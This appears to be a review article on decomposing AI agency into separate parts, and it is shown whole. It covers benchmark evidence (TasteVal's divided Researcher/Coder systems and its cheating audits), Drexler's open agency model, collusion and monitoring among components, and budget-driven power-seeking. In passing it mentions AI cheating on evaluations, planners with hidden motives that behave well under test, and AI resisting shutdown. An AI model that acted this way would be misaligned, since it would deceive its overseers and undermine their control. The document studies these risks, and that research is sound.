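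This is weaker support than it first appears for Soares's argument that skill at long tasks and wanting are more or less the same thing. Long tasks do require adaptability, because an agent that can't adapt will stop at the first obstacle. But adaptability is only the capacity to change methods when circumstances change, and wanting in the behaviourist sense also requires the target to stay the same while the methods change. A good taxi driver can find a way round roadworks to any address without caring about any of the addresses, and a planner that takes its goal as an input could be just as adaptable.

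Newer and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so even two unrelated abilities may be highly correlated across a set of models. With a correlation of 0.95, adaptability scores would account for about 90 per cent (0.95 squared) of the variation in software scores among the agents tested, in a linear fit. That would not show that training an agent to be more adaptable made it better at software, let alone that either change gave it a goal.

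Another result in the same work fits Christiano's position slightly better. A test lasting about ten steps strongly predicted scores on many tests that run for hundreds. If short tasks draw on most of the same abilities as long ones, any tendency towards wanting that comes with competence may have no special connection to task length, as he argued. But the tests measured success rather than wanting, and both men expect success to increase.

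### Dividing the work

According to the coupling objection, separate parts should work less well than parts that have adapted to each other. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides one of the few direct measurements of this. To test how well models design AI research experiments without also testing how well they write code, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. A Researcher described experiments in words and interpreted the results. A Coder, always the model Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and sent back a report. The Researcher never saw the code, and software blocked it from running experiments itself.

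The task instructions supplied the goal, the Researcher did most of the planning, and the Coder supplied implementation capacity. Both had some situational awareness. The Researcher could read the instructions, the data and the reports, while the Coder also knew what had gone wrong in the code. The separation was incomplete because the Coder had to plan how to carry out each request.

Twenty models took the Researcher's role in eight tasks, and each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work with the same Coder and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that baseline, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A planner can therefore do better than experts while the Coder does all the hands-on work.

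To see whether the split held models back, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. It reached 0.84 times the experts' efficiency in the divided system and 0.80 times as a single agent. The division did no detectable harm on these tasks, but the ratio of the two scores is 1.05 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the data are compatible with a loss of nearly a third or a gain of two thirds. The divided system, with its monitors and other helpers, cost nearly twice as much, at an average of $190 per attempt against $101, although the single agent ran about three times as many training runs. The divided system's Coder also used a lower reasoning setting, which makes the comparison imperfect.

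Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found much larger effects from dividing work. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, which breaks easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task set. Errors grew 17.2-fold by the final output when agents worked independently, and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work.

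Kim and colleagues split tasks among whole agents, each with its own language model, memory, tools and way of choosing actions. A decomposed agent would instead split the features of agency, for example by having one part plan and another carry out the plans. The results are still relevant to decomposed agents, because both designs require condensing one part's information into a message that another part can use. The losses on sequential planning, and the benefit of a coordinator that catches mistakes, fit the suggestion in "Decomposing Agency" that scaffolding could be the bottleneck.

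Two differences between the studies may explain why division hurt performance much more in Kim and colleagues' experiments than in TasteVal. In TasteVal, a single Researcher kept the whole line of thought and could use as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as it liked within the time limit. Kim and colleagues held total computing constant, so each member of a team had less room to think, and a long chain of reasoning ended up in pieces. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for keeping planning in one place than for keeping planning and action together. TasteVal's divided system also cost more to run, so it might have done less well if both designs had had the same budget.

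Neither experiment separated planning from goals, but another part of TasteVal shows how hard it could be to separate them cleanly. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how they calculated it. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks neither fall was statistically significant. In almost every run, the models made up their own tests of success, which Opus 5.0 often built from public data that matched its guess about the hidden data. A planner given a vague goal has to fill in the rest, and its own preferences, if it has any, could affect how it does so without contradicting its instructions.

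TasteVal also tested prediction, the ability a Scientist AI would offer without planning. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments and forecast the scores. They have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. AI was not building theories in 2024, and none of the 540 model submissions in TasteVal contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required one.

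### Cheating

Tests of misbehaviour look more directly relevant to ulterior motives. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model audit every TasteVal run for scores obtained by breaking the task's rules, and checked the cases it flagged by hand. The audit flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credited carefully written prompts and tasks that left little room for cheating. When Opus 4.8 did the whole job alone, its final submission broke the rules in one of 48 runs.

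That is good news about behaviour, but cheating is a poor measure of whether a model has goals of its own. An agent that games a test may be pursuing the goal it was given, a high score, while ignoring what the score was for. A low rate of cheating also doesn't show that a model has no goals of its own. Its developers may have trained it not to cheat, or it may have a goal that cheating on these tasks would not advance.

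A third of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn rejected involved training on data that the rules reserved for checking progress, which was the most common violation. Training on this data is a shortcut to a better score on the assigned task, so a hidden agenda isn't needed to explain it.

### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Both experiments show that capability is a poor guide to the rest of a system's character. Everitt and colleagues found able models that made little effort, and Jaffe and Sherburn found strong models whose final submissions showed no cheating. The two studies also found opposite faults. A model that measures a block once and gives up is doing too little to achieve its goal, while an agent that cheats is often doing too much to satisfy the literal wording of its goal. Neither looks much like the single-minded planner in the theoretical arguments, though such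 a planner might have reason to look ordinary in a test.

The clearest conflict is between Everitt and colleagues' block-stacking experiment, where ability and goal-directedness were not strongly related, and the work of Brown and colleagues, where adaptability and success at software tasks rose together. Much of the conflict comes from differences in measurement. Everitt and colleagues divided out each model's ability, while Brown and colleagues compared raw scores, which favor more capable models on both adaptability and task success. If the correlation Brown and colleagues found disappeared after a similar correction, it would be evidence about capability alone. Nobody has yet published that comparison for the same set of models.

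Christiano's proposed test, which gives one planner different goals, is still the most direct way to look for an ulterior motive. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to it, using environments that contain several goals at once. Its agent coped well with intermediate goals and with changes that left a task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The effect of such a cue would disappear once the cue was removed, whereas an ulterior motive would carry over to the next task. The researchers also looked for the goal inside the agent with probes, simple tools that try to read information from a model's internal activity. To probe for an ulterior motive, researchers would first have to guess what it might be, because they don't know it in advance as they do the user's goal.

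## What separable agency would change for safety and strategy

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect that people will by default build systems of every kind, and that local incentives will shape much of what gets built, but they don't think the result is inevitable. Individuals can build towards a future they believe in, and people could collectively agree to avoid some parts of the design space, especially if good alternatives are readily available.

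Some alternatives to autonomous agents already exist. *Keep The Future Human* points out that some of the most capable AI systems, such as those that recognise speech, make scientific predictions or play games, are fairly narrow tools. AI can speed up physics, for example, by giving physicists better tools. This makes it easier to do without autonomous agents in fields where experts know what to ask for. It helps less with open-ended projects, where somebody has to keep deciding what to try next.

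Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think some research should continue to assume that unitary agents will predominate, but that researchers should say when they assume it. For example, people who argue that an AI will resist shutdown usually assume that one system has the goal, the plan and the means of acting. Stating the assumption makes it easier to see which conclusions hold without it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also want more work on the case where unitary agents don't predominate.

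*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* sets out different strategies depending on whether advanced AI will be agentic by default and whether AI agents will seek power. If both are true, people should avoid building advanced AI. If agents would seek power but advanced AI need not be agentic, people should avoid building agents and use other AI to develop defences quickly, since a single dangerous agent could be enough for catastrophe. If AI is agentic but doesn't seek power, people may have to treat it as a peer with moral claims. If it is neither agentic nor power-seeking, misuse becomes a main concern. The paper gives the advice to avoid agents on the assumption that nobody has extra incentives to build them. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect people to build agents along with everything else, so defences would matter even more.

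People sometimes compare artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a second species, which has its own interests and competes for resources, and sometimes to electricity, which has no interests and powers whatever people connect to it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suspect that the truth is somewhere in between, and the four features of agency help show what that could mean. A planning oracle is like electricity in that it serves whatever goal it receives, but it also chooses the means. A program that keeps calling the oracle with one fixed goal and money to spend behaves more like an organism, for as long as somebody keeps it running. One LessWrong commenter strongly endorsed the remark about the truth being in between, and thought that stories of AI doom rely on weakly supported "second species" intuitions, though things could still go badly without a second species.

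### The open agency model

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) gave the most developed design for keeping the features of agency separate. It builds on Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which treated advanced AI as a growing set of services instead of a single mind. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) presented this line of thought as a reason to consider which institutions people will need to direct intelligence.

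Developing a drug is one of Drexler's examples of a suitable task. People state the goal in a prompt, with a budget and other constraints. Several models propose plans, other models compare and criticise them, and people use these criticisms to choose one. Separate agents then each carry out a limited part of the plan, with a fixed schedule and budget. Monitoring systems report problems so that people can revise the plan. The process discards most proposals. Drexler thinks a unitary agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game, where one person would normally do the whole job.

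The model separates roles, and an arbitrarily capable system can fill any of them. It therefore guards against a planner with ulterior motives by making systems compete, not by keeping the planner weak. Suppose each critic has an even chance of noticing a harmful feature in a plan. If ten critics judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. If all ten are copies with the same blind spot, the chance is still one in two. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later restatement, relies on adversarial roles, diverse training and restricted communication to keep the systems from colluding. These measures should help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

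One commenter doubted that choosing among proposals would give people much control. Picking one item out of N conveys log₂ N bits about what the chooser wants. Even someone who could read four billion proposals would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious proposal contains thousands of bytes. The commenter preferred to show people two drafts at a time and revise after each answer, because four billion drafts shown in pairs would yield two billion bits. This arithmetic understates the value of a veto, since a single "no" can stop a disastrous plan. But choosing among proposals conveys so little that the planners' own tendencies will probably settle most of the details.

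Drexler also claimed that merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks, and that "any gains in simplicity would be illusory", but he offered no measurements. A critic called the proposal technically ungrounded and thought a closer look might show the opposite. The critic wanted a comparison based on control theory, game theory and the study of institutions, and complained that Drexler had portrayed unitary agents as worse than they need to be. Developers can give a unitary agent a deadline and a budget too, and can make it write out its plans.

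The experiments on divided systems don't settle this, because none of them compared a full open agency with a unitary agent. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* cites the spread of AI products with many components as a sign that development is moving toward the kind of system Drexler describes. That is weak support for separation, because one model can still hold the goal, make the plan and direct the action while it calls dozens of tools. The cost is also uncertain. A defender of the open agency model guessed that cross-checking answers would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware, and thought companies would pay for it where they were accountable for harm.

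### Checking and connecting the parts

Separation could help auditors by letting them change one input while holding the others fixed. They could, for example, run Christiano's test for ulterior motives on the planner alone. That is much harder with a unitary agent whose goal is somewhere in its parameters.

Separable agency could also reduce the number of checks. Suppose a system has four parts and its developers keep five versions of each. Auditors need 20 checks if they can approve each part on its own, but 5^4, or 625, if each combination might behave differently. Adding a new version of one part means one more check in the first case and 125 in the second. The saving is real only if the checks cover how the parts affect each other. Drexler's critic argued that the whole can drift even when every part is ethical, just as good people can make up a badly behaved corporation. Auditors would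 therefore still have to understand the combined system.

They would also have to decide how far to look inside the planner. In comments on the Alignment Forum, Drexler argued that people need to understand proposals more than the process that produces them. A plan has to name concrete actions for other systems to carry out, and evaluators can reject any plan that is poorly explained. The critic replied that auditors must also examine the model's internal activity while it plans, to check that the plan isn't deceptive. The route planner with a hidden bonus supports the critic, because someone could understand the instruction "Take Route B" without learning about the sponsor's shop.

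Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also note that passing context between the parts, especially situational awareness, can add meaningful overhead. If a project had 100 planning steps and its planner kept no memory between calls, giving it 20,000 tokens of background each time would mean processing two million tokens in all. A 500-token summary would reduce the total to 50,000, but might omit a fact the planner needed. Better scaffolding, such as persistent memory, could make the overhead small.

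The most efficient way for models to communicate may also be the hardest to audit. Drexler sees strong advantages in letting models exchange numerical representations instead of words. Other models could probably learn to explain these messages, but he thinks relying on that would be unwise.

### Power-seeking in the whole

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas ask how power-seeking and instrumental convergence apply to agents made of separate parts. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* suggested pressure for larger budgets as one mechanism. Suppose evaluators always choose the proposal most likely to succeed. Extra money helps with almost any project, so winning proposals tend to ask for more. If each winner asks for 5 per cent more than the last, after 20 rounds the budget is 1.05^20, or about 2.7 times its original size. This can happen even if no planner wants money and every critic is honest.

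A defender replied that every deceptive answer leaves a record, and that people will stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. But the commenter had already assumed that the components were honest, and was worried about the system they form. Drexler gives a better answer in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Finishing an assignment on time and within budget is a bounded goal, and doing it well means using fewer resources. This answer holds as long as somebody outside the process sets the budget. If the evaluators also set the next project's budget, that budget can grow as the proposals do.

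Replacing the whole system's goal could also be harder than changing a prompt. The critic observed that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, and that their goals can be notoriously hard to change.

### Individuals and institutions

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also ask whether easier decomposition would shift power from individuals to institutions. An institution can add one feature of agency at a time because it already has job descriptions, reports and approval procedures to connect its parts. It can hand some planning to a model and change nothing else. A person can consult a planning oracle, but still has to follow the advice and find the means to act on it.

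Cheap planning would also give individuals advice that only large firms can afford now. Drexler expects AI to bypass inflexible organisations entirely. Even so, if everyone can get good plans, the advantage will probably go to whoever has the most money and staff to carry them out, usually an institution. The suppliers of planners could gain too. Cotton-Barratt writes in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* that Drexler says little about the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can build. If those companies built ulterior motives into their planners, everyone who used them would get distorted plans.

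Some people support separation because they worry about a different shift in power, from humanity to AI. One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* worried that even well-aligned autonomous agents would "gently" disempower people. Another replied that an aligned agent wouldn't do this to anyone who objected. The counterargument was that people's autonomy would still depend on the goodwill of something far more powerful than they are.

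### Measuring and limiting agency

Agreeing to avoid part of the design space requires a way to tell which systems are in it. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose treating agency as a property that regulators can measure separately from intelligence. They divide it into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it can proceed without human oversight), and goal persistence (how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles).

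Their method would use the model's internal activity. Developers would train one probe to read the level of each property and another to find a direction in the activity that changes it. While the model runs, software would apply

h ← h + αv

where h is the activity at a chosen layer, v is the direction for one property, and α is the strength of the change. A controller would adjust α until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". They suggest low rigidity and independence but high persistence for AI in critical infrastructure, and more independence for a research assistant.

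With a scale for measuring agency, regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and cap agency across all systems. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. Boddy and Joseph hope to reduce the risks that motivate Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI while keeping some benefits of limited agency.

They report no experiments and say that the approach needs testing across domains and designs. The sliders act only on the model, so the loop around it could keep an agent persistent even if the model's persistence reading is low. Preference rigidity is a better target for this method, because a preference that stays the same across tasks is close to an ulterior motive. A regulator who wanted to limit the other two properties would also have to inspect the scaffolding.

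### Races and the demand for agents

A commenter on "Decomposing Agency" imagined a superpower that believes it is losing an AI arms race and tells its system to improve itself as fast as possible. A unitary agent would probably be the quickest way to do that, and following the order would require situational awareness and power-seeking. Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, describes a grimmer version, in which unitary systems rapidly gain capabilities and end the world before people working with divided ones can save it.

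In reply, Drexler proposes using the bounded systems first. They could excel at engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks, and people could use them to build strong physical defences while defenders still control most resources. More agentic systems could then plan freely, "but with limited effect". This works only if the defenders have a head start and the bounded systems are good enough to help them build these defences in that time.

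Soares doubts that separate services could be both strong enough for this and safe. He made that objection in an imagined dialogue with Drexler. Drexler replied that his argument about collusion doesn't assume limited intelligence, because cooperation against people would be fragile even among superintelligent systems. He thus accepts that one part may be very powerful and relies on the other parts to contain it.

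In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler also argues that persistent uncertainty about AI's development and military uses makes racing for dominance risky. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that a larger share of resources matters less when the total could grow a thousandfold, assuming that the value of resources rises with the logarithm of their quantity.

Suppose, under this assumption, that two rivals hold one unit each and AI could multiply the total by 1,000. An equal split would be worth ln 1,000, or 6.9, to each side, while a 90 per cent share would be worth ln 1,800, or 7.5. If failure left a side where it is today, with a value of ln 1 = 0, even a side certain to win the race should accept no more than an 8 per cent risk of failure to get the larger share. With tenfold growth, it could accept up to 20 per cent. But a government that fears attack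 may care more about its rival's strength than about its own wealth. Drexler grants that abundance doesn't provide security, and says that cooperation would also require verification and defences that work.

People may want agents even without a race. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* argued that a full set of AI services would include developing task-oriented agents, and so could do whatever people might want from a self-improving AGI agent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* replies that this doesn't show people will build AI that way. Some valuable tasks may be easier to automate with a unitary agent, and a developer who expects a large reward for being first may take the easier and riskier option. Cotton-Barratt also points out that Drexler hasn't said much about when people would want agents anyway.

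Buyers may want to drop human oversight. When a commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that so many human decisions would make it slow, a defender replied that AI could evaluate the plans, and would have to when they contained terabytes of machine instructions. The commenter withdrew the objection. But automating the evaluation also removes much of the human choice that distinguished the design from an autonomous agent. The critic of Drexler's efficiency claims expected the design and autonomous agents to converge once the work became too complex for people to supervise.

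One commenter on "Decomposing Agency" supported limiting agency, hoping that people could build agents with only as much of it as a task requires. Human scientists, for example, have more than science needs, including biological drives, unrelated goals and a desire to stop others from interrupting them. Practice with slightly superhuman agents might also teach people to handle stronger ones. But the commenter didn't think limiting agency would be enough "unless the problem is easy", in which case other solutions would work too. The approach could still be useful as one of several safeguards, particularly if it gives people time to develop the others.

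### Reception

A LessWrong moderator curated "Decomposing Agency" despite disagreeing with parts of its structure and content. The moderator praised it for "going for the throat" in a way that little recent safety research did. Nearly all arguments for existential risk from AI depend on some idea of agency, so the moderator thought clearing up confusion about agency could greatly affect how people try to reduce the risk.

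Looking back about a year later, one author was glad to have written "Decomposing Agency" but still had more questions than answers. The essay had changed how they thought about AI risk in ways they couldn't yet explain, though they hoped they might in 2026. Cotton-Barratt has since invited readers of Drexler to work on the closely related question of when people should still worry about misalignment if safety can come from the design of a whole system.
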